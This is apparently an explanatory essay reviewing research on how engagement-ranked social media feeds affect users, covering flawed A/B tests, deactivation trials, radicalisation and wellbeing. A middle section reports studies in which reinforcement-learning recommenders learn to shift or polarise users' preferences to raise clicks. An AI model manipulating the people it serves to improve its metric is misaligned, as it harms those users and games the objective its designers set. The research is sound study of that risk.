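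*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who compete for recommendations and can raise engagement either by making better posts or by using tricks such as clickbait. If the set of posts is fixed, ranking by engagement produces the most engagement by definition. Once creators respond to the ranking, it can produce less engagement than ranking by quality would, and it can leave users worse off than random recommendations.

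In a simplified model, a user gains 1 + q − g from a post, where q is the quality the creator put in and g is the amount of trickery. She ignores any post that would give her a negative gain, and a post's engagement score is q + g. Tricks take almost no effort, so creators under engagement ranking add them until g is about 1 + q, where she is nearly indifferent and gains about 0 from whatever she sees. If the platform instead picked at random among the posts she would accept, creators would have no reason to add tricks or quality, and she would gain 1.

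Suppose the platform tests random selection on 1% of users. Creators still write for the other 99%, so the 1% see the same baited posts and gain nothing. Their engagement also falls, because random selection shows them fewer of the highest-scoring posts. The company would conclude that engagement ranking is better in every way, although users would be better off if the platform switched everyone to random selection.

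The model makes strong assumptions, including that users can judge a post before they open it. Immorlica and her co-authors found support in Twitter data for one of its predictions, that better posts also contain more tricks. They did not test the result about users' welfare on a real platform.

*More on experimental equilibrium effects*, by squidgetx, a former employee of an unnamed social media company, describes much the same problem in a real test. A small group of users lost ranking for a few weeks. They spent less time on the site, scrolled past more stories and engaged less with meaningful content, which an internal report presented as proof that ranking is good for users. Squidgetx objects that years of ranking had shaped what people and the company posted. Because an algorithm picked out the best posts, posting too much had no downside, so the feed without ranking was full of material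 that might never have existed if the site had never had it. The story is anonymous and impossible to check, but the objection applies equally to the leaked Facebook test in which users of a chronological feed hid many more posts.

The political scientist Kevin Munger points out that ranking models also learn from each round of posting and viewing, so creators, viewers and the algorithm all adjust to each other at once.

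Companies can reduce the problem by dividing both creators and viewers into sealed groups, so that treated viewers see only treated creators. But sealing also changes the feed. Researchers at Snap, which owns Snapchat, measured this by giving every group the same algorithm and varying only the share of creators whose posts each viewer could see. Their paper, *The Price of Isolation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), reports that cutting that share from 70% to 10% reduced the time people spent on posts from new, unfamiliar creators by 12.3%. The effect on the whole feed was about a tenth as large. The loss comes partly from having fewer good matches to choose from. In their model, it need not shrink as the platform grows if the best matches are rare and much better than the rest.

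### Quitting alone and quitting together

The strongest evidence that individual and collective effects can differ comes from a study of what people would accept to give up social media. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, ran experiments with more than 1,000 American college students in 2023. They used a bidding procedure with real money at stake, which gives people a reason to state their true price, and asked for three prices for leaving a platform for four weeks:

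1. How much would you need to leave on your own?
2. How much would you need if the other participating students at your university were also being paid to leave?
3. How much would you need, or be willing to pay, for all participating students, including you, to leave?

The researchers told students that the mass departure would go ahead only if two thirds of those at their university signed up. A negative number in the table means users would pay for the departure to happen. For comparison, the team repeated the study with map and navigation apps, which give people much less reason to feel left out.

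| Average price among users | Leave alone | Leave while others are also paid to leave | Everyone leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | $55 | $39 | −$24 |
| Instagram | $47 | $37 | −$6 |
| Map apps | $49 | $41 | $17 |

The average TikTok user wanted $55 to leave by herself and would have paid $24 for everyone to leave. The two answers are consistent if other people's use makes life worse for those who stay off. Let u(1, X) be the value of using TikTok when a share X of other students use it, and u(0, X) the value of staying off. Then u(1, X) − u(0, X) = 55 and u(1, X) − u(0, 0) = −24. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives u(0, X) − u(0, 0) = −79, so staying off TikTok while other students use it is $79 worse than if nobody used it. The most common reason people gave for still using the platforms was the fear of missing out.

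The TikTok result is solid within this sample. The average of −$24 is nearly five standard errors from zero, and 60% of users would have paid for everyone to leave. On Instagram, 46% would have paid for this, and the median user wanted $10 to go along with a mass departure. The Instagram average was −$6, which is less than one standard error from zero given the wide spread reported in the appendix by Bursztyn and colleagues. So the study shows a trap for a majority of TikTok users and a large minority of Instagram users.

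The sample also has limits. About two thirds of the students were women, and Bursztyn and colleagues report that only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study. Students who could not imagine giving up the app had good reason to decline, and their absence would make the platforms look worse than they are. Doubts about whether the mass departure would happen may have had the opposite effect. Instagram participants put the chance at only about 45%, and those who thought it more likely gave more negative valuations.

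In an A/B test, everybody else is still on the platform. If a company took TikTok away from a random 1% of these students, they would be worse off and would want it back, which would look like evidence that the product was doing them good. The trap shows up only in the price students put on many people leaving together. But these prices are for a month's access, and they do not show whether TikTok made anyone depressed or more hostile to political opponents.

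### Who is left on the platform

Tests also mislead when a change slowly alters who uses the product. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) shows how with a simple model. The same number of new users arrives in every period, some from a group that the algorithm serves well and some from a group that it serves badly. Each user then leaves with probability (1 − q)(1 − e), where q is the quality of her recommendations and e is her own tendency to stay, which the platform cannot see. Eventually arrivals balance departures and the number of users settles, which Ma calls the steady state.

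In his worked example, q starts at 0.75 for the well-served group and 0.25 for the badly served group, and e is 0.75 or 0.25, with every combination equally common among newcomers. A new algorithm raises quality for the badly served group by 75% and lowers it for the well-served group by 6.25%. The number of users peaks in the second period at about 0.6% above the old level, drops below the old level in the seventh, and ends up permanently about 3.5% lower.

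The gain appears before the loss because badly served users leave quickly, so better recommendations soon keep more of them. Well-served users leave slowly, so a small fall in quality takes many periods to show, but there are many more of them to lose. If a period is a month, as it might be for a subscription service, the results of a six-month test would still have favored the change, though a long enough test would eventually show the net loss.

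This is a thought experiment, and the reversal occurs only when the proportional improvement for the badly served group is more than nine times the loss for the other group. In the same model, a survey of current users will overstate the quality of recommendations because it leaves out the people whom the feed has driven away. In the original steady state, the badly served group makes up half of newcomers but only a quarter of current users, because many of its members have already left. The average newcomer gets recommendations of quality 0.5, while the average current user gets 0.625.

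### Switching a feed off need not undo it

Many experiments study the effects of a platform or feed by taking it away. In a deactivation experiment, researchers pay randomly chosen users to leave a platform for a set time. The method works if leaving reverses the effects of joining, but it may not. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare such an experiment to a trial that pays long-time users of Duolingo, a language-learning app, to stop for a week. The users would still speak the language afterward, but that wouldn't show that the app had taught them nothing.

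Suppose that years of use have shifted an attitude by 0.1 SD, and that half of the shift fades every two years after a person quits. Six weeks after quitting, about 4% of the shift, or 0.004 SD, would have faded. An experiment would need about a million people in each group to detect this change, although the original effect was 25 times larger.

A feed can also leave lasting changes in a user's network. If she followed accounts the algorithm suggested, she still follows them after it is turned off. An experiment on X found that turning the algorithmic feed on shifted users' political views, but turning it off didn't shift them back.

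### Do randomised trials understate the harm?

Academic researchers face most of the same problems, because their experiments also usually randomise individuals. Randomised trials of social media often find small or conflicting effects on things like polarisation, while studies of the spread of the internet and social media across regions find more hate crime, less trust and more support for populist parties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that the trials may have missed effects. To draw conclusions about society from such a trial, we must assume that the effect on a whole society over years equals the sum of the effects on individuals over weeks.

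Researchers have used a power grid to illustrate how such a test can miss harm. Suppose a team wants to know whether surges in demand cause blackouts, so it creates surges at a few randomly chosen substations. The rest of the grid compensates, nothing fails, and the team concludes that surges are harmless. If it creates surges at many substations, the whole grid goes down, including the substations in the control group. The team again sees no difference between the two groups and concludes that surges have nothing to do with blackouts.

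*Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026) distinguishes between local and global interventions. The published trials mostly study a local intervention, in which one person quits while her friends stay on, whereas critics of social media are talking about a global one. The effects can differ because users pass content on to non-users, moods spread between people, people who quit alone are left out, and institutions such as schools and newspapers adapt to a world in which everyone is online.

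None of this shows that the trials *understate* harm. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say that both the size and the direction of an estimate can mislead, and in one of their examples, experiments overstate a benefit. Community Notes, a programme that attaches crowd-written corrections to misleading posts, reduces sharing by individual users by a seemingly large amount in experiments. But a model of how posts spread predicted that the programme would barely change how much misinformation people see overall, because posts travel widely before a note appears. Observational data were consistent with that prediction.

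A natural objection is that an effect no trial can detect is also hard to establish by any other method. Studies of the internet's spread compare places that got connected early with places that got connected late. Bak-Coleman and colleagues concede that early places may differ in wealth and other ways, that the internet can affect politics by routes other than social media, and that the comparison becomes impossible once everyone is online. They argue that agreement between methods is still reassuring because different methods have different flaws. But it is reassuring only to the extent that those flaws are independent, and many of these studies rely on the same kind of rollout. According to Techdirt's *Yet Another Massive Study Says There's No Evidence*, a National Academies committee reviewed the wider literature on teenagers' health and found that it did not support the conclusion that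 social media causes changes at the population level.

Trials with null results still limit how large the direct effect could be. Cunningham complains that people say the large trials on Facebook found "no effect" when they mean no effect larger than about 0.03 SD. If a trial has ruled out any *a* above 0.03 in the formula a + b × (share of friends), someone who believes that the true collective effect is 0.1 must also believe that *b* is at least 0.07, more than twice the largest possible direct effect. Bursztyn's results make such a ratio conceivable, since non-users valued their loss from other people's use at $79, while each user valued the platform at $55. But those are prices from one sample of students, and we can't simply apply the ratio to mood or politics.

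Results also go out of date. In *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, Munger repeats his argument that one-off field experiments on online behaviour lose their value quickly because the platforms change so fast. A result from an old feed, whether null or positive, is weak evidence about a new one.

Researchers could settle part of the dispute by assigning whole groups of friends together. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no trial that has done so for all of a person's friends and family, but a partial version looks feasible. If researchers randomly assigned schools of 500 students, and 2% of the variation in students' mood lay between schools, the similarity between schoolmates would multiply the required sample by 1 + 499 × 0.02 ≈ 11. Detecting a collective effect of 0.1 SD would then take about 17,600 students, or 35 schools, in each arm of the trial. The trial would capture the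 pressure on students to use the platforms their classmates use, but not the effects of newspapers, politicians and professional creators changing their behaviour to suit the algorithm, because they would still be posting for the whole country.

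## Do feeds change what people want?

A user may also change in ways that improve the metric. Suppose a feed turns someone with a mild interest in politics into someone who clicks on every angry post. Her clicks, watch time and return visits all go up, so the change would look like a success in an engagement test of any length. Researchers call this an induced preference shift, a change in what a user wants caused by what the system showed her.

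Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the best-known version of this charge in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He argued that an algorithm designed to maximise clicks does better to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable" than to show people what they already like, because a platform can more easily find items that a predictable person will click on. People with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so he thought such algorithms pushed people towards extremes, and he listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. Simulations show that an algorithm could get more clicks this way, but it is much harder to establish whether any platform's algorithm has done so.

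### How a learning system could come to change its users

A recommender system can learn to manipulate users without anyone programming it to. The usual ranking formula scores each post by the user's likely response to that post and ignores the post's effect on her later behaviour. Reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward over many steps, takes that effect into account. If showing a post today makes clicks more likely next week, an RL system can learn to show it, even if the extra clicks come from a change in the user.

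Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that a recommender judged on how accurately it predicts clicks can improve by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. They call an algorithm's effect on its own future data auto-induced distributional shift. This shift isn't always bad (a good collision alarm also changes the data it sees, because drivers crash less), but designers may not realise that their system can improve its score by changing its users. The same problem can arise whenever people train a system on human feedback.

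Making the system myopic, so that it maximizes only its immediate reward, may not solve the problem. In one test, an agent repeatedly chose between cooperating and defecting. Defecting raised its score by half a point in the current round but lowered it by a full point in the next, so a myopic agent should always defect, and ordinary myopic learners did. The researchers then trained many myopic learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Large populations often ended up cooperating, because the learners that happened to cooperate scored better and got copied.

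A company's launch process roughly amounts to keeping the versions of its ranking formula whose users are most active after two weeks. Even if every version is myopic, this process could select one that changes its users without anyone intending it.

Krueger and his co-authors also simulated a news site where seeing an article raised a user's interest in its topic, and users who liked the top article came back more often. Copying the best learners made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also shifted users' interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. A system can thus make its audience more predictable without changing anyone's mind, by driving away the people it predicts badly.

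*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) distinguishes manipulation that looks deliberate from side effects. A recommender exploits "user tampering" if, in at least one situation, it would make a different recommendation had it learned in a world where recommendations could not affect users' preferences.

The simulation had three news sources (left, centre and right) and gave each user 30 recommendations. A "strong left" user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centre or right-wing one. Seeing articles from the opposing side made users more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to a maximum of 75%. This rule greatly simplified field evidence that seeing a lot of opposing content can polarise people.

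Suppose each right-wing article multiplies the strong-left user's chance of clicking on left-wing ones by 1.1 (an invented figure). Showing her 30 left-wing articles would get 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. Showing her seven right-wing articles first would get only 0.7 clicks but would raise that chance to its ceiling of 0.75. The next 23 left-wing articles would then get 23 × 0.75 = 17.25 clicks, for a total of about 18.

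The algorithm learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session identifying whether the user was left-wing, right-wing or centrist. It then showed left-wing and right-wing users mostly articles from the opposite side for the second quarter, and articles from their own side for the rest. Centrists, whom it could not polarise, got centrist articles.

A crude alternative that made ten random recommendations and then stuck with the most-clicked source earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because the algorithm learned to tamper every time they retrained it, even though a much less manipulative policy did about as well. It could also be reassuring, since a platform might be able to give up tampering without losing much reward. But the ten random picks included some opposing articles, so the alternative also polarised users a little by accident.

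### Could a company see the shift coming?

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to check for preference shifts before launch:

1. Train a model on records of what past users saw and chose, so that it learns how their preferences move.
2. Use the model to simulate how the same users would change under the new algorithm.
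3. Compare this with how they would change if they saw items at random. The paper calls this the "natural" shift.
4. If the two differ a lot, investigate, or retrain the algorithm with a penalty for the difference.

Nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly, so the team tested the method on simulated users. These users tended to drift towards preferences that were easier to satisfy. The table shows the value of the items users chose, judged by three sets of preferences.

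| System | By their preferences at the time | By their original preferences | By the preferences a random feed would have produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| RL | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| RL with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

An engagement test would measure only the first column of numbers, where ordinary RL scores much higher than the other systems. But its choices had no value when judged by what users originally wanted. The myopic system shifted users' preferences in the same direction, though less.

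The penalty fixed most of this but lowered engagement by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. The paper calls this loss slight, but few platforms would. The benchmark also has a deeper problem. People's tastes change for good reasons, and a random feed influences them too, so distance from the benchmark is only a rough sign that something has gone wrong. Carroll and colleagues accept this and present the benchmark as a cautious starting point.

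If people change in the way these simulations assume, an algorithm with enough data to pick up the pattern can learn to exploit it. The simulations are not evidence about deployed systems, because in each one the researchers wrote the rule by which users change. Carroll's team also chose a setting in which an RL system would act on its incentive, and they say that real settings may differ.

That second condition is hard to meet. If a single post shifts a user's tastes by 0.001 SD, a learning algorithm has as much trouble detecting the shift as an experimenter would. However, platforms have enormous amounts of data, and by 2021 Facebook had begun using reinforcement learning in parts of its service. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

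### Did YouTube radicalise its viewers?

The most studied real case is YouTube, which a 2018 New York Times op-ed said might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems on users* (2024) describes audits of YouTube's recommendations that reached opposite conclusions. Ledwich and Zaitsev examined recommendations among 800 political channels and concluded that the algorithm favoured mainstream and neutral content over radical content. Another team found a filter bubble, a feed that mostly matches the user's existing views, which was strongest for right-leaning users.

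Differences in method probably explain some of the disagreement. YouTube's suggestions depend on what an account has watched, so an auditor who starts with a blank account may get different suggestions from one who first trains the account on partisan videos. Audits also record what YouTube suggests, which is only indirect evidence of what people watch and even weaker evidence of what they come to believe.

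Records of real people's browsing give a more consistent picture, and sceptics rely mainly on them. In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, a review in Nature, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) argue that most people see little false or extreme content and that those who see a lot usually went looking for it. Fewer than 10% of YouTube viewers saw any video from an extremist channel in autumn 2020. In the second half of that year, 6.3% of users accounted for 79.8% of exposure to these channels. Only 0.4% of the algorithm's recommendations led to such a video.

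The heavy viewers had often expressed hostile sexism and racial resentment in earlier surveys. Many subscribed to the channels or arrived from fringe sites such as 4chan. In another study, 41% of views of far-right videos followed a link from outside YouTube, while 36% came directly after another video on the site. In a third study, researchers trained bots on real people's viewing histories and let them follow the recommendations. The bots watched less partisan content than the people did.

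This is strong evidence against the idea that YouTube was turning large numbers of ordinary American viewers into extremists in 2020. It is weaker evidence about earlier years, because YouTube changed its recommender in 2019 in response to criticism, and Budak and colleagues acknowledge that the problem may have been worse before then. It also does not show where the demand came from, since someone who expressed racial resentment in a survey may already have spent years on the site. Many of these studies also lack data from phones, and most cover the United States and Western Europe.

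The sceptics' conclusion is also narrower than their paper's title may suggest. They want platforms to be accountable for what reaches the small groups of heavy viewers, where they think the risk of real-world harm is greatest, and they expect worse problems in countries where platforms spend less on moderation. Their evidence concerns false and extreme content, so a feed could still change people's tastes in celebrities, shopping or ordinary politics without affecting any of these figures.

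In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) directly tested the effect on attitudes by building a YouTube-like site with real videos and varying how partisan its recommendations were. Across four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, more partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect. Participants watched for 23 minutes on average before answering the surveys, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*.

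Twenty-three minutes of video is a short time in which to change someone's politics. In an earlier draft, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023) acknowledged that academic experiments can only detect effects above a certain size. If each experiment had about 2,250 people in two equal groups, the sample-size formula given earlier puts the smallest reliably detectable effect at about 0.12 SD. An effect that large from so little video would be very surprising.

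Whether a much smaller effect would matter depends on how quickly it fades. Suppose each day of partisan recommendations shifts a viewer's attitudes by 0.001 SD. If nothing faded, they would shift by 0.37 SD in a year, which is a large change. If each day's effect halved every week, the total would level off at about 0.01 SD. Budak and colleagues point to research showing that media effects on attitudes usually decay quickly, so the smaller figure is more likely for typical viewers. Their argument implies that the few people who watch such content constantly are the most likely exceptions.

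The PNAS experiments also kept each viewer's choices from affecting anyone else's feed. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports that both practices had those effects in experiments with hundreds of people, where the rankings changed as participants used them. These experiments were too small and artificial to settle what happens on YouTube, but they included the feedback between users that the larger experiments left out.

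### What happened when a platform switched personalisation off

The largest test of whether a feed drives demand for hateful content comes from India. Kalra (2024), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, worked with an unnamed TikTok-like platform with nearly 200 million users. The platform replaced the personalised feed with randomly chosen posts for about a million users (0.5%), who were compared with four million who kept the normal feed. This is close to the random benchmark that Carroll and colleagues had proposed, but with real users instead of simulated ones.

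Kalra concentrated on "toxic" posts, political posts that attack India's Muslim minority, which she identified with the help of a Google tool that scores abusive language. Over the first month:

- Users saw 27% fewer toxic posts and shared 20% fewer.
- Time on the platform fell by 35%, or about five minutes a day.
- Users became 18% *more* likely to share the toxic posts that they did see.

The users who had seen the most toxic content beforehand drove the results. They sought out posts that the random feed no longer showed them and were likely to leave the platform. In a later survey, they reported spending more time on other platforms. Kalra estimates that a 1% cut in exposure to toxic posts reduces sharing of them by only 0.16%. At that rate, a 27% cut in exposure would lower sharing by about 5%, so most of the 20% fall in sharing probably came from people using the app less.

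She also surveyed about 8,000 users and found no difference in political attitudes. Her estimate is precise enough to rule out an increase of even one percentage point on an index of progressive views that averaged 14% in the control group.

These results are evidence against the idea that the feed kept producing a taste for hateful content that would fade once the supply stopped. They are weaker evidence on whether years of personalised feeds had helped to form that taste, since switching off a feed may not undo its effects. Users could also find similar content elsewhere, and a test on 0.5% of them gave creators no reason to change what they posted.

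### Finding a taste or creating one

A week-long campaign on another short-video platform shows how hard it can be to tell whether a recommender has discovered a preference or produced one. To encourage people to go to bed, the platform boosted videos of celebrities urging viewers to rest. The boost ran between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen group. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports that this group's late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign and its total use by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the platform removed the boost.

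Luo and colleagues explain this as preference discovery. In their view, the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos and rarely showed them any, so it could not collect the data to correct its estimate. The campaign forced the videos into their feeds, users responded, and the recommender adjusted and went on showing related content. On this explanation, the campaign changed the platform's information about its users rather than their preferences.

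The explanation fits the persistence well, and the researchers had detailed logs of what each user saw and how the feed changed afterwards. But those logs would look much the same whether a user acquired a taste for celebrity videos during that week or had always had it. Either way, the user now clicks on the videos and the recommender shows more of them.

Using an app can also make people want to use it more. The economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tested this in an experiment published in 2022 as *Digital Addiction*. They temporarily paid people to use social media less, and those people kept using it less after the payments stopped, as they would if use were partly a habit. Participants also cut back substantially when they could set limits on their own future screen time, which suggests that they had been using the apps more than they wanted to.

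This is a modest kind of preference shift. It concerns how much people use social media and can happen without the algorithm changing their opinions. Any enjoyable product might cause it. It is still a problem for a platform's tests, because a change that strengthens the habit will look like one that improves the product.

### What people click and what they say they want

If engagement measured what users wanted, a feed ranked by engagement should please them more than an unranked one. Smitha Milli and colleagues tested this on Twitter in February 2023, without the company's involvement. They recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of them, along with the ten latest tweets from the accounts they followed. Users then rated the tweets from both feeds in random order.

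| | Engagement-based feed | Chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Political tweets expressing anger | 62% | 52% |
| Political tweets hostile to the other side | 46% | 38% |
| Political tweets from the user's own side | 50% | 48% |
| Political tweets from the other side | 16% | 11% |

Users felt worse about their political opponents after reading tweets the algorithm chose, by 0.17 SD. When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, they rated the algorithm's choices only slightly higher than the chronological ones overall (0.06 SD), and rated its *political* choices lower (0.18 SD). The last two rows are also evidence against the filter bubble, since the algorithm showed people more tweets from the other side.

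This is good evidence that people's behaviour differs from their stated preferences, at least on politics, but not that the feed changed what they wanted. If the algorithm had led users to like what it showed them, they should have said they liked its political tweets, but they said the opposite. A simpler explanation is that people react to provocative posts they would rather not see, and a system trained on those reactions shows them more.

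The study's participants were younger and more Democratic than Americans in general, and they reacted to individual tweets, so the 0.17 SD does not measure how long the feeling lasted. Testing whether feeds on the same platform, now X, shift political views for longer requires experiments that follow people over weeks.

Asking people what they want also has a drawback. Milli's team re-ranked about 20 tweets for each user by that user's own ratings, and the feed became less angry and less partisan. But almost all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side, and hostility towards opponents did not fall. When the researchers ranked by the ratings and broke ties against hostile tweets, users were just as satisfied and the feed was much less divisive. They had only those tweets to choose from and could not measure how the new order would affect engagement.

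## Do social media platforms lower wellbeing?

Milli's participants said whether they wanted to see particular tweets, but their ratings don't show whether they would be happier without Twitter. To find out, researchers have paid people to leave a platform and later asked them how they felt. American adults who left Facebook for a few weeks felt better than those who stayed, by 0.05 to 0.1 standard deviations on average. Most of the disagreement is about what such a small effect means, whether it applies to teenagers, and how much of it is due to the ranking algorithm.

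### Paying people to leave

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, ran a deactivation experiment in the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They recruited people who used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day and would give it up for a month for $102. According to *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (2020), a paper on tools for limiting Facebook use, 580 of them deactivated their accounts and 1,081 served as controls. The people who left spent more time with friends and family, and also more time watching television alone. They reported higher wellbeing and went on using Facebook much less after the payments ended. (The experiment also affected their politics and news knowledge.)

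A much larger experiment was part of a joint project between Meta and unpaid outside academics around the 2020 presidential election. For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (2025), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for one. Both groups signed up and began deactivation in the same way, so the comparison measures the effect of five more weeks away.

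Afterwards, participants said how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed and anxious, and the team combined the three answers into one index. Some people in the six-week group went back to the platform early. To allow for this, the team divided the difference in mood between the groups by the difference in how much they had used the platform. For Facebook, the difference in use was 0.87, where 1 would mean that everyone paid to stay away had done so.

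Leaving Facebook improved the index by 0.060 SD, with a margin of error of about 0.03. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD. The Instagram result would be significant on its own (p = 0.016), but the team had planned to test 61 outcomes, most of them political, and about three of those would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. After the team corrected for this, only the Facebook result was still significant.

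Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved the most, by 0.111 SD, more than twice as much as any other group defined by age and sex. The team had not planned this analysis, and the evidence that the four groups differ is borderline (p = 0.062). But critics had singled out young women on Instagram well before the analysis, so the result is harder to dismiss than one for an arbitrary subgroup. Leaving Facebook mainly benefited people over 35.

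People who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it but only 9 fewer minutes on phone apps overall, because they used other apps more. People who left Instagram moved all the time they saved to other apps. David Lazer, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University he found it remarkable that people felt better even though they had shifted to other social media.

Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the experiment, and the sample left out anyone unwilling to leave Facebook for $25 a week. Participants knew they were being paid to stay away, which may have affected their answers. The midterm experiment found larger benefits among people who were unhappier to begin with, but the bigger experiment found no significant difference in benefits between happier and unhappier people, or between heavier and lighter users.

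### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Deactivation experiments look at scattered individuals who stop using a platform after years on it. Critics ask what happens when a whole community gets a platform at once, and a study of Facebook's early history comes closer to answering that.

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread college by college until it opened to the public in September 2006. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, worked out when it reached 775 colleges, partly from archived copies of its home page. They matched these dates to a long-running survey of students' health, and their main estimate uses about 360,000 responses.

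Their method, difference-in-differences, compares changes over time. Suppose that poor mental health rises by 0.10 SD in a year at a college that has just got Facebook, and by 0.02 SD at one that hasn't got it yet. If the two colleges would otherwise have followed the same trend, Facebook caused the remaining 0.08. (These numbers are invented.)

The estimate was 0.085 SD, with a 95% range of roughly 0.02 to 0.15. The effect grew over the first few semesters. It was stronger among students whose age, sex and other fixed traits made mental illness more likely. These students also became more likely to be diagnosed with depression, have therapy and take antidepressants. Students also reported more often that poor mental health had hurt their academic work.

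The main weakness of the study by Braghieri and colleagues is that Facebook did not choose colleges at random. It went first to more selective ones, whose students already had worse mental health. This is not a problem if the gap was steady, and the data show no sign that it was widening before Facebook arrived. The researchers also compared students at the same college in the same survey who had been exposed for different lengths of time, which avoids comparing colleges. The survey did not record who used Facebook, though about 85% of students at colleges with access had a profile by September 2005.

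The researchers think that Facebook made it easier for students to compare themselves unfavourably with others. The harm was greatest among those likely to feel left out, such as students who lived off campus, came from poorer families or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority. Students also changed their beliefs about how much their peers drank, but not about how much they used other drugs, which fits what people posted at the time.

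This study also gives some evidence on whether a platform does much more harm when a whole group uses it than when one person does. Facebook's arrival at colleges raised severe depression by 0.07 SD, and the midterm experiment found that leaving Facebook reduced feelings of depression by 0.09 SD. If other people's use did much of the damage, the college effect should be much larger than the individual one. Braghieri and colleagues therefore lean towards direct use as the main cause, but they warn that the two studies differ in period, population and method. In Bursztyn's experiment, the price students put on everyone leaving TikTok together still suggests a collective effect, but one that these mood scores did not pick up.

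### What a small effect means

Allcott and Gentzkow's team calculated that leaving Facebook would move a typical user from the 50th percentile of emotional state to the 52.4th. If mood follows a normal distribution, a randomly chosen person who left would be in a better mood than a randomly chosen person who stayed about 51.7% of the time, compared with 50% if leaving had no effect. Hardly anyone would notice a change like that in themselves. The team also calculated that the average effect across the questions and platforms is equivalent to 3.8% of people answering that they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes".

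Gaps between groups of people, and the effects of treatment, give a sense of scale.

| Comparison | Difference in SD |
|---|---|
| Five further weeks off Instagram | 0.041 |
| Five further weeks off Facebook | 0.060 |
| Facebook's arrival at a college | 0.085 |
| College graduates and other adults | 0.09 |
| People earning $50,000–100,000 and people earning less than $50,000 | 0.16 |
| Average psychological intervention | 0.27 |
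| Fall in the mental health of Americans aged 18–24, 2008–2022 | 0.37 |
| Republicans and Democrats | 0.48 |

Leaving Facebook did 22% as much good as the average psychological intervention, and leaving Instagram did 15% as much. That average comes from a review of 419 randomised trials of interventions including cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness. For someone with depression who has to choose, therapy is the better choice. But most people aren't in therapy and billions use social media, so the smaller benefit of leaving could still matter across the population.

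Small average effects can matter for a population because they push some people over a threshold. If 10% of people are distressed enough to count as depressed, a platform that raised everyone's distress by 0.05 SD would increase that share to about 10.9%, and a 0.1 SD rise would increase it to about 11.9%. Among 100 million users, that is 0.9 to 1.9 million more people with depression. Braghieri and colleagues did a version of this calculation with a clinical questionnaire, and estimated that Facebook's arrival raised the share of students with depression from 25% to 27%.

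My example assumes that the platform affects everyone equally. The same average can also result from severe harm to a few users, as shown earlier, or from a mix of people whom the platform helps and people whom it harms more. These cases call for different policies.

Sceptics can fairly reply that a shift of 0.05 SD in survey answers is small enough to arise if participants guess what the researchers expect, or if the kind of people who finish the last survey differs a little between groups. The election-project team found that accounting for the second possibility did not change the results much, but they could not rule out the first.

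### The dispute over teenagers

None of these studies included children. Yet the public argument is mostly about them, and it rests on weaker evidence.

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt has made the best-known case against the platforms, in a 2023 essay titled *Social Media is a Major Cause of the Mental Illness Epidemic in Teen Girls* and in his 2024 book *The Anxious Generation*. He argues from the fact that depression and anxiety among American teenagers rose sharply in the early 2010s, just as smartphones and social media took over their social lives. The rise was largest among girls, who use visual platforms such as Instagram more than boys do. Girls who use social media heavily are also much more likely to be depressed than girls who use it lightly. He also argues that a teenager cannot escape the harm by quitting alone, because her friends still socialize online.

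There is little doubt that depression rose among young Americans, but the cause of the rise is disputed. Braghieri and colleagues cite national survey data in which the number of Americans aged 18 to 23 who had a major depressive episode in the previous year grew by 83% between 2008 and 2018.

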